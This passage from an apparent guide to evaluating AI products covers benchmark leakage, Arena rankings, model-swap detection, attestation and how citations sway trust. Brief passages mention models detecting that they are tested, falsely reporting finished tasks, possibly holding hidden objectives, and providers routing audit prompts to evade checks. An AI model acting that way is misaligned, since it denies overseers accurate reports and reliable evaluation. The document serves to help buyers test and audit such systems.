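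Leaked questions are harder to spot. Developers train models on text from the web, where test questions and answers often circulate. Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's questions have leaked and the model would get 60 per cent right without having seen them. If it remembers every leaked answer, it scores 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68 per cent. A buyer with some technical help can rewrite a few dozen questions with new names and numbers. A much lower score on these than on the originals suggests that the model was relying on memory.

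Some testers keep their questions secret to prevent leaks, but this also prevents outsiders from examining them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of evaluators that hide some or all of how they test. It also points out that models may overfit to a popular ranking, doing well on its format and usual topics but less well elsewhere.

### Rankings by public vote

Arena, the best-known ranking of chatbots, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was formerly called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores that allow for the strength of each opponent. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 per cent of the votes between them, and a model with a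 17-point lead wins about 52 per cent.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests and found that a few companies tested many private versions and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released its Llama 4 models. The highest of many scores is usually partly due to luck, so it exaggerates the model's quality. In the paper's simulation, taking the best of 20 versions added about 50 points.

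*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes submitting the same model to Arena's real ranking twice without telling Arena. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena rejected much of this. It said that any company may test as many versions as Arena has capacity for, under a policy published in March 2024, and that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. It also objected, correctly, that the two copies' margins of error overlapped. Each margin was roughly 20 points either way, so the experiment is better evidence that small gaps in the ranking mean little than that any company gained much. Both sides had an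 interest in the outcome, since most of the paper's team worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, and Arena was defending its own product.

The size of the gain probably depends on how the versions differ. If their scores differ only by luck, new votes will correct the score, as Arena argues. But if voters do prefer one version, perhaps because its answers are longer and more cheerful, its high score will last. That score accurately measures what Arena's visitors like, but it is much less useful to a buyer who needs correct tax advice.

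Something like this happened with Llama 4. Meta's entry in the ranking, labelled "Experimental", was a version customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made this clearer, and that they were changing their rules and adding the publicly available version. A company that chose Llama 4 for its rank would have downloaded a different model, so a buyer also has to confirm that the system it receives is the one that was tested.

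Training on questions like those in a test can also raise a model's score. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but other tasks showed limited benefit. This shows that a model can get much better at one kind of test without getting much better at other tasks. It doesn't show how far a model would climb in Arena's live ranking because, as Arena objected, ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge. Singh and colleagues do report, however, that ArenaHard results and the live ranking agree closely.

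Roof and Drew reported in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that Arena's customers included OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, which pay it to evaluate models. By October 2026 investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), and its annualised revenue had reached $100 million in June. Arena describes itself as the neutral third party that the industry needs. Buyers should know about its customers' payments, just as they should know that Evolv paid for its scanner test, but the payments don't make Arena's ranking wrong.

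Arena also argues that fixed benchmarks fail once models detect that they are being tested. It has added a ranking of how often models do things nobody asked for, credit statements to the wrong source or falsely report finishing a task. These faults matter a lot to companies that let AI agents work unsupervised. IT之家 adds that businesses increasingly want to know which model suits their own work, and a general ranking can't show that. A buyer can reasonably use one to shortlist three or four models, then put those through the five steps.

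### Demonstrations

A claim about capability, such as "it can negotiate supplier contracts", usually comes with a demonstration. One success shows only that the tool can do the task once, under conditions the vendor chose. The vendor may have rehearsed the example or picked it from many attempts, and can cut failures from a video. Even a run of successes may be luck, since a tool that is right 80 per cent of the time will get ten cases in a row right about one time in nine.

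The order of the cases can also matter. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine that they were military operators looking for security risks, or moderators protecting children from harmful images on social media. Each person watched an AI system classify 14 images. Some saw no mistakes, and the others saw one false alarm, either severe or mild, which came first, last or at a random point. Everyone then rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5.

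Trust averaged 2.72 when the system made a severe error on the last image and 3.35 when it made a mild one, although it had got 13 of 14 images right in both cases. In the military setting, a severe error at the end lowered trust by about 0.85 points compared with no error. In the social media setting, the drop was 0.55 points, which was not statistically significant.

The evidence about timing alone is weaker. Average trust was 3.11 after an error at the start and 3.01 after one at the end. When Freel and colleagues left out the people who saw no errors, the combined effect of timing and severity was not statistically significant. The participants were playing a role online, with nothing of their own at risk. The earlier studies that Schlicker and colleagues reviewed suggest that early errors damage trust more, but experiments with robots have had mixed results.

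Still, some of them came to think better of the system as the session went on. One who saw it fail on the first image wrote that it went "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Freel and colleagues warn that designers could use this effect, deliberately or not, by arranging for a session to end well. A vendor could do this in a sales meeting by showing the weak case early and finishing with a run of successes.

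Fourteen images are too few to judge with much confidence whether a system is accurate. One mistake in 14 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 69 to 99 per cent, wherever in the sequence the mistake comes.

A buyer can take over much of the demonstration by bringing 20 cases of its own, shuffling them and refusing to send them in advance. Two or three should have no right answer, to see whether the tool flags them. Running a few cases three times will show whether the answers change. Someone should write down every result as it appears, and the team should count the errors before anyone discusses how the meeting went.

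## Confirming that the system in use is the one that was tested

A buyer that has tested a tool on its own cases also needs to know whether the vendor is still running the same model. Most customers use the model through an API, a connection over which their software sends text to the provider's computers and gets text back, so they may see no change when the provider switches to a different model.

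### Why the model changes

The simplest reason a provider might run something other than the tested model is cost. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a provider can save memory by storing them less precisely, which is called quantisation. Seventy billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each but 35 at 4 bits, so the model fits on fewer chips. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider may also send requests to a less busy model when demand is high, without meaning any harm.

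Compression doesn't always make a model much worse. In one set of tests, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2 per cent on a general knowledge benchmark at full precision and 77.8 per cent at 8 bits. But the much smaller Llama-3-8B fell from 20.4 to 15.2 per cent on a maths benchmark.

Providers also update models without telling anyone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model). Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x", asked for a single token (a word or piece of a word) in reply, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. Those probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the team counted only large, sudden shifts. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

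All but three of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and whose users might expect more stability. When the team asked about some of the changes, Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Some of the changes may have been harmless, because the method can't distinguish a new model from a new chip or a software update.

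The same weights can also behave differently under different settings. Temperature controls how random the answers are, penalties discourage repetition, and a system prompt adds the provider's instructions to every conversation. Chauvin and colleagues note that altered system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok on X three times in 2025. xAI blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

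Customers who buy access to a model through a reseller have to trust the reseller as well as the developer. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell it. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers, and the operators of 15 of the 17 gave no transparent information about who they were.

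### Comparing the service with a trusted copy

Asking a chatbot which model it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that models named at most their model family and developer, and that a hidden instruction to claim to be Llama usually changed the answer.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes comparing the service's answers with those of a copy of the model that the tester trusts, such as the published weights run on the tester's own computer.

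1. Choose the prompts. They used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked for a continuation of up to 50 tokens.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from each source, using the same settings. That makes 250 answers from the service and 250 from the copy. One answer per prompt would show little, because a model usually words its answer differently each time.
3. Measure how alike the answers are. For any two answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token or character.
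4. Combine the counts into one number. Add the average similarity among the copy's answers to the average among the service's answers, then subtract twice the average similarity between the two sets. If both sources run the same model, the result should be close to zero. Suppose the averages are 12 for the copy, 14 for the service and 10 between them. The result is 12 + 14 − 20 = 6.
5. Find out whether chance could explain it. Mix the 500 answers together, deal them at random into two groups of 250 and calculate the number again. This is a permutation test. If only 3 of 1,000 random deals give 6 or more, chance is a poor explanation and the two sources probably differ.

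In simulations, the test typically caught a known change, such as quantisation or a hidden watermark in the text, 77 per cent of the time. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of no more than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. The test should wrongly fail at most about one faithful endpoint in a hundred, so chance would explain less than one of the eleven. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test they took, and Amazon's failed several. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that changes a model's answers. Liang, a co-author, also co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this, and its code and data are public.

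A difference doesn't mean the service is worse. On a coding benchmark, the distance between two providers was only moderately related to the gap in their accuracy. A pass doesn't prove the models are identical either, since the test covers only the prompts in it. A provider could also recognise the prompts and send just those to the real model, or swap the model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues found that when 20 per cent of answers came from a compressed model, the test did no better than chance.

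### What the later audits found

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three resellers. They used a fingerprinting tool, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed this check. At two resellers, "GPT-5" looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Not every mismatch would have saved the reseller money, since one reseller's "GPT-5-mini" looked like the larger GPT-5.

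Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also tried the tools on services they had set up themselves, so they knew the right answers. The fingerprinting tool wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the faithful services and missed 5 per cent of the swaps. Equality testing wrongly flagged about 5 per cent and missed 19 per cent. A failed check is therefore strong evidence of a swap, but the researchers caution that it doesn't prove which model ran or that the operator meant to deceive.

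Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 per cent of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37 per cent through each of the three resellers. Yet the fingerprinting tool identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. Nobody outside knows the cause, which may be a setting such as how long the model reasons before answering. Accuracy can fall this much even when the fingerprint matches, so a customer has to repeat some of its accuracy test on the service it actually uses.

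Mainstream providers differ from one another too. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested endpoints by asking for random numbers and strings, because models favour some "random" choices over others. Fourteen of 15 pairs of providers offering the same model gave detectably different answers, which the paper attributes to quantisation and software differences. The method can also estimate what share of requests a provider has rerouted. For pairs of models it could distinguish well, it detected rerouting of 30 per cent of requests 85 per cent of the time on average.

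If almost every pair of providers differs, a difference is weak evidence of cheating. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to distinguish ordinary differences in settings from model swaps. The tester runs the claimed model locally and calculates how improbable each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it. A different temperature makes the whole batch more or less probable, so the method corrects for any shift that the answers share. Individual answers from another model still look improbable after this correction. The method flags the service if more than about five to eight of 200 answers remain extremely improbable.

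On 26 endpoints with ordinary declared settings, the method's false alarm rate never exceeded 7 per cent. When another model had written a tenth of 200 answers, the method detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and request type, for under $0.16 in API charges. Equality testing adjusted to tolerate the same range of settings never detected the main substitutes on short answers.

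The method almost never detected the previous release of the Qwen model in long answers from the developer's own platform. Three endpoints that openly served Qwen at 4 bits also passed nearly every time, so a customer worried about compression needs another check. The method also requires published weights, so it can't be used on models such as GPT and Claude.

### Attestation

In all of these tests, the provider controls everything except the questions. Attestation gives the customer evidence from inside the provider's computer. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected part of the hardware that encrypts its memory and stops even the machine's operator from reading or altering what runs there. The hardware calculates a hash of the software it loads and signs it with a key that outsiders can't extract. The hash is a short code that changes if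 any part of the software does. Anyone can then check the signature and compare the hash with that of the approved version.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to link a test result to the model that answers users. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep its questions secret so that nobody can train on them, so both send their material to the enclave encrypted. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record of the score and the hashes of the model, test code and questions. Later, an enclave that serves users loads the model and stops if its hash doesn't match the record. Each answer comes with a signature that ties it to the audited model and its score.

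The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip, which was also about 100 times faster. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip; the paper's figure of 21.7 times is for the processor without the enclave. The team had to compress the model to 4 bits to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on general knowledge, against 58.9 per cent for the 16-bit version on the graphics chip, though the two runs also had different limits on text length. An audit of the compressed model is therefore poor evidence about the full one, even though the enclave can certify that it was made from the full model.

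Newer hardware has removed most of the performance overhead. Cai and colleagues found that total output on an Nvidia H100 chip fell by under 3 per cent when it handled 64 requests at once, but by 15 per cent with a single request. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead at under 7 per cent for an 8-billion-weight Llama and close to zero for a 70-billion-weight one. Nvidia's later Blackwell systems also encrypt the links between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), so a model can be spread over several chips. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports the first case in which outside benchmark developers used enclaves to test a frontier-class proprietary model without either side revealing its secrets.

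Few customers can ask for attestation yet. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any attested service, and Google's Vertex AI doesn't offer one to customers who use Gemini through the API.

Attestation moves trust from the provider to the hardware maker. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the customer also relies on the maker's signing service and on an up-to-date list of approved hashes. Researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. Running the audit on two makers' hardware lets a customer choose which maker to trust, but it also gives attackers two chances to steal the weights. The hash only identifies the model, so a model that gives dangerous medical advice also has a valid hash.

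### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on special hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then send a proof with an answer. The proof is a small file that the provider couldn't feasibly produce unless a calculation with those weights had given that answer. The customer can check the file without learning anything about the weights. The customer still has to trust the software that turns the model into equations and, in many systems, whoever generated the proof system's initial parameters, because that party may be able to forge proofs.

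Producing the proofs takes far longer than producing the answers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the zkLLM system takes 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, though checking the proof takes only 2.4 seconds. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but relies on weaker assumptions than full cryptographic proofs. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that zkLLM can produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, and that another system, zkPyTorch, needs 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B. At zkPyTorch's speed, proving a 500-token answer would take nearly 21 hours.

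The largest model so far is Llama-2-70B, and the proof covered only part of the calculation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) split one run into 163 chunks and had the computer commit to the results at every boundary between them. They then proved the two end chunks and three chosen at random from the other 161, which took 21 minutes on a machine with two terabytes of memory. If exactly one of the 161 chunks were false, the check would have a 3/161 chance of catching it, or just under 2 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take 160 independent checks of the same fault. This version also isn't zero-knowledge, so the proof may leak information about the weights.

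A valid proof can come from a version of the model that answers differently from the one that was tested. Lim and Yong's system produces proofs for a converted version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. In their tests, the converted version and the original agreed on the most likely next token about 85 per cent of the time.

Proving that a random sample of requests was processed correctly takes much less computation than proving it for every request. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that sampling detects swapped models, excessive compression and overcharging for tokens while reducing throughput by less than 1 per cent. If a provider swaps the model for a tenth of its requests and an auditor checks 50 at random, the chance of catching at least one swap is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 per cent, assuming that each check is reliable. The provider must finalise its records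 before it learns which requests the auditor will choose.

A commitment identifies a set of weights but doesn't link them to the product name a vendor advertises, so the tester has to record the commitment when it runs the test. Even a proven test score may not carry over to new cases. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes models that pass a certified test on a fixed dataset and then behave badly on fresh data of the same kind.

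### Choosing a check

A customer of a closed model has no published weights to compare with, but it can save the model's answers on the day of its accuracy test and use them as a reference. Gao and colleagues' method works just as well for comparing the same service at two different times. This comparison can show whether the model has changed since the customer tested it, but not whether the provider was serving the advertised model on the first day. For an open-weight model, the customer can save work if the developer publishes a tool for checking other companies' services. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) mentions one, the Kimi Vendor Verifier.

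Chauvin and colleagues' hourly check can monitor an endpoint continuously for about $0.14 a year, but only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model providers, returned the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheap alternative that uses only the text of the answers and reports a test of it on 131 endpoints.

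A regulator inside the company can also calculate the hash of the weights on the live servers itself. But a matching hash doesn't show how the model will behave in situations nobody tested. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no test of outputs can show that a model has no hidden objective.

| Access | Check to use | What it can show | Whom you still trust | What it leaves open |
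|---|---|---|---|---|
| User with a chat window | Save 20 of your own questions with several answers to each, and repeat them every month in new conversations | A large change in behaviour | The vendor, for the model's name and settings | Compression, small updates and occasional swaps |
| Customer with an API | Save ten answers to each of 25 prompts on the day of the accuracy test, then rerun the equality test monthly; compare open-weight models with the published weights | A shift in the answers since the test, or a difference from the published model | Whoever supplied the reference copy | The cause of the shift, swaps of a few requests, and special treatment of test prompts |
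| Regulator with on-site access | Record the hash of the weights during the test and require attestation in the live service; otherwise, check the live servers and demand proofs for randomly chosen past requests | Which weights produced the checked answers | The hardware maker, or whoever set up the proof system | Whether all users' requests go through the checked machines, and whether the model is any good |

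## Testing citations, explanations and displays of reasoning

Once a buyer has confirmed which model it is using, its staff still have to decide whether to believe each answer. Most products offer some help beside the answer, such as a numbered citation, a short explanation or a panel showing the model's reasoning step by step.

A buyer should ask whether a citation, explanation or display of reasoning makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer, and whether it reflects how the system produced its answer. A display can do well on one test and badly on the other. A system may write an answer first and then look for a reputable page to cite, and an accurate account of bad reasoning may still persuade people. Testing the effect on people requires a group of users, but one careful person can do much of the work of checking whether a display reflects how the answer was produced.

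### The false trust rate

The false trust rate is the share of the answers people accept that are wrong. Suppose a tool answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong.

| | Right answers accepted (of 60) | Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | All answers accepted | False trust rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the display | 35 | 15 | 50 | 30% |
| With the display | 38 | 27 | 65 | 42% |

The display led users to accept 3 more right answers and 12 more wrong ones. Their false trust rate was slightly higher than the 40 per cent they would have had by accepting all 100 answers without reading them.

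The false trust rate also depends on how often the tool is wrong. If the same users accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers from a tool that made only 10 mistakes in 100, the rate would be about 11 per cent. A buyer should compare two versions of a display only on the same mix of right and wrong answers. The buyer should also count how many right answers people reject, because a user who accepts only one answer, which happens to be right, has a false trust rate of zero but has rejected the other 59 right answers.

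### What citations do to trust

Citations can raise trust even when they have nothing to do with the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people typed their own questions into a website and got ChatGPT answers of no more than three sentences. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five numbered links. Some people got links to pages that a Google search had found for that answer, while others got random links left over from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

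Answers with citations got higher trust ratings than answers without, and five citations did no better than one. Random citations also raised trust, but less than relevant ones. Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.77 per cent), even though holding the mouse over a link to see its address counted as checking.

People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Checking may have exposed bad links, or people may have checked the answers they already doubted. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because participants chose what to check. Answers with random citations averaged 7.55 when somebody had checked them, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Ding and colleagues found that irrelevant links raise trust, but they didn't vary the accuracy of the answers, so their experiment doesn't show how many more wrong answers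 people accept as a result.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 American adults, who read real Google AI answers on topics such as inflation and vaccines. Reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. The increase was just as large when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. It was larger among people without a college degree, and it was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics.

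Some answers had coloured highlighting to show how confident the model was in each passage. This lowered trust, even when some of it marked high confidence. A vendor that judges its design by how much users trust it therefore has a reason to add links and leave out the highlighting.

Readers differ in how closely they look at citations. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' votes between AI search tools and found that answers won almost as much favour for irrelevant citations as for supporting ones (0.27 against 0.29 in its statistical model). But *SciArena* (2025), which covers a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, found that users clearly preferred relevant citations attached to the right statements. Human judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. A vendor's test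 on scientists may therefore be a poor guide to how the public will use the same links.

### What explanations and reasoning do to trust

Explanations can reassure people without informing them. Researchers test for this with placebo explanations, such as "we chose this because our system found it suitable", which give no useful information. In a 2019 study by Malin Eiband and colleagues of a system that recommended healthy choices, placebos changed people's reported trust as much as real explanations did, according to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025). *Beyond Satisfaction* also describes a study in which placebos raised trust only when people thought they came from a human, so the effect may not occur with every system.

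The placebos in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) were harder to spot. People had to judge how large a prediction model's error was, and some of them read a fluent AI-written explanation that belonged to a different case. They were right 45.8 per cent of the time, compared with 47.9 per cent for people with the correct explanation and 45.0 per cent for people with none. Chance could easily explain those differences, but average confidence still rose slightly, from 3.81 without an explanation to 3.90 with the wrong one and 3.95 with the right one. The increase for the placebo narrowly missed statistical significance.

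A display of reasoning can also lead people to neglect what they know themselves. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. In the first half, participants saw each candidate's scores for education and experience. In the second half, they also saw a score for personality fit, which affected who was a good hire. The researchers told them that the AI never had this score. For each candidate, participants decided alone, read the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

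In the second half, people who saw only the recommendation agreed with it 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 81.3 per cent for those who also saw a short version of the AI's reasoning and 81.7 per cent for those who saw a long one. The difference is small, but seeing the reasoning made people's own knowledge less useful to them. Having the personality score improved accuracy by 18.2 points for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 for those who saw the short version and 15.0 for those who saw the long one.

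In the first half, when the AI had as much information as the participants, showing its reasoning made people slightly more accurate, because the AI's judgments were better than theirs. A doctor who has examined a patient is closer to the participants in the second half, since the software has only the notes. But the experiment used an artificial formula and members of the public. Experienced staff might defer to the AI less, or more if its reasoning uses their jargon.

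*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared four displays with an answer shown alone. The participants were high school graduates, and the maths, physics and chemistry problems came from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could follow an explanation but not solve the problem. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

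| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust rate | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| An explanation of why the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
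| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

The two-sided explanation had the lowest false trust rate and led people to accept the fewest wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures only partly support this, because the false trust rate was highest when people saw the answer alone. Compared with that group, people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones, so they were as accurate as the two-sided group. Only the one-sided explanation led people to accept more wrong answers than they did when shown the answer alone.

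The study is also too small to rank the displays reliably. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so each percentage in that column has a standard error of about 5 points, and the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7. The two-sided explanation beat the bare answer by 7.3 points in that column, which could easily be luck.

Users' opinions of a display were a poor guide to its value. In 83 per cent of cases, more than for any other display, people said the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written those explanations afterwards. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6 per cent and judged 66.7 per cent correctly. A vendor's survey showing that customers like its explanations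 is therefore weak evidence that the explanations help them.

### Which flaws readers miss

People who read the reasoning notice some faults much more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people an AI's moral judgement of a scene, along with its reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Each person saw one example, and the researchers had planted a flaw in most of them.

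About 69 per cent of people noticed a contradiction and 66 per cent noticed an invented detail, but only 39 per cent noticed a missing important step. About 16 per cent reported an error when there was none. People who missed a flaw trusted the system about as much (3.12 out of 7) as people who read sound reasoning (3.23), while those who caught one rated their trust at 1.99.

A confident tone made errors harder to spot. People caught 50.4 per cent of errors when the text used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and 40.5 per cent when it used words such as "definitely" and "obvious". Their stated trust hardly changed with the tone, so a survey about trust would not have shown the effect.

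Missing steps were also the most common flaw in reasoning written by six models, appearing in roughly 56 to 68 per cent of the examples, though some of these steps may have been too obvious to mention. Like people, AI checkers missed omissions more often than contradictions, catching 30 to 68 per cent of the planted omissions and 70 to 94 per cent of the contradictions. Asking a checker specifically about omissions raised its detection rate to 90 per cent, but it then also flagged half of the sound examples. A hospital testing WardBrief, the invented tool that summarises patients' notes, would need to plant omissions to find out whether its doctors notice them.

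### Running the test on a product

A buyer can test whether a display helps its users by keeping the display fixed and varying the quality of the answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is a good model. The researchers had 162 people check facts that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals, and made 30 per cent of the answers wrong on purpose. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third read an explanation written by the same AI model.

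People accepted 71.5 per cent of answers with the article, 64.7 per cent with the paragraphs and 86.5 per cent with the explanation. They were quickest with the explanation, taking 25 seconds an answer compared with 46 with the article. Their overall accuracy was similar, at 85.7 per cent with the article, 83.1 per cent with the paragraphs and 80.8 per cent with the explanation. These averages imply that they accepted about 26 per cent of the wrong answers with the article, 19 per cent with the paragraphs and 60 per cent with the explanation. Overall accuracy stayed similar because people with the explanation also accepted nearly all the right answers.

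The researchers told the model to justify each answer, so its explanations were more one-sided than a vendor's might be. They also told participants that a different AI would check the answer, although the same model wrote both the answer and the check. Telling them this probably made the explanations more convincing.

A buyer can run a similar test in five steps.

1. Collect about 40 questions whose answers the buyer already knows, with a right and a wrong answer to each. Mistakes the tool made during the accuracy test are the best source of wrong answers, because invented ones may be easier to spot. The two kinds should match in length and detail.
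2. Produce the display in the same way for every answer, with the same layout and number of links, so that its appearance doesn't give away which answers are wrong.
3. Divide the users at random. One group sees the answers with the display and the other sees them without it. Both groups get the same share of wrong answers, and nobody sees the same question twice.
4. Ask people to accept or reject each answer, and give them a reason to care, such as a small bonus for each correct judgement.
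5. Count the accepted right answers and the accepted wrong answers separately, then calculate the false trust rate for each group.

A display helps if people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. If people accept more of both, the buyer has to decide whether the extra right answers are worth the extra mistakes.

The test needs many judgements. In the example with 40 wrong answers out of 100, the difference between false trust rates of 30 and 42 per cent has a standard error of about 9 points, so it could be due to chance. With 1,000 judgements for each version, such as 20 from each of 50 people, the standard error falls to about 3 points, or somewhat more because one person's judgements tend to be similar.

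The buyer can also add a third group that sees the same kind of display with the wrong content, such as links or explanations from other answers. If this group trusts the answers as much as the group that sees the real display, people are probably responding to the presence of a display rather than its content.

### Checking that citations exist and support the answer

Invented sources used to be the main worry about AI citations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study by Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55 per cent of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18 per cent.

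More recent products that search the web do better, but still cite pages that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested 53,090 web addresses cited by ten models and agents. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 per cent of the links didn't open, and 3 to 13 per cent had probably never existed. Two "deep research" agents, which write long reports after many searches, invented 10.7 per cent of their links, compared with 4.8 per cent for ordinary chatbots with web search. Nearly all of that difference came from Google's agent, since OpenAI's invented only 3.5 per cent.

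Most of these systems date from 2025 or earlier, and a vendor can now fix much of the problem cheaply. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing their own links, the share of links that didn't open fell below 1 per cent. A product that still shows many dead links probably has no such check.

A working link may lead to a source that does not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,863 citations that AI agents gave for biomedical claims. Only about 0.7 per cent were invented, but 15.9 per cent of the real ones did not support the claim. A buyer who checked only that the sources existed would have missed nearly all the bad citations.

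To check a citation, the buyer opens the link and finds the passage that should support the sentence. If the page is missing, a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, shows that it once existed. If there is no copy, the address was probably invented, although the archive doesn't hold every page. The buyer then compares the passage with the sentence for numbers, dates, the people studied and the degree of certainty. For example, a study that found fewer strokes among patients over 70 doesn't support the sentence "this drug prevents strokes". Sentences without a citation also need checking, since a tool could cite the easy statements and leave the doubtful ones uncited.

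Checking 20 citations is often enough to expose a serious problem. If 16 per cent of a tool's citations don't support their sentences, the chance of finding at least one bad citation among 20 is 1 − 0.84²⁰, or about 97 per cent. If only 2 per cent are bad, the chance is about 33 per cent, so 20 good citations don't prove that the rest are good.

The source may also be unreliable. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports a test of a government-funded service that answered questions about the European Union before a referendum. When the service searched the open web, experts objected to a source in over a third of its answers, nearly always because they found it untrustworthy or irrelevant. Readers could not have detected the problem from the quality of the answers, which were fluent and on topic.

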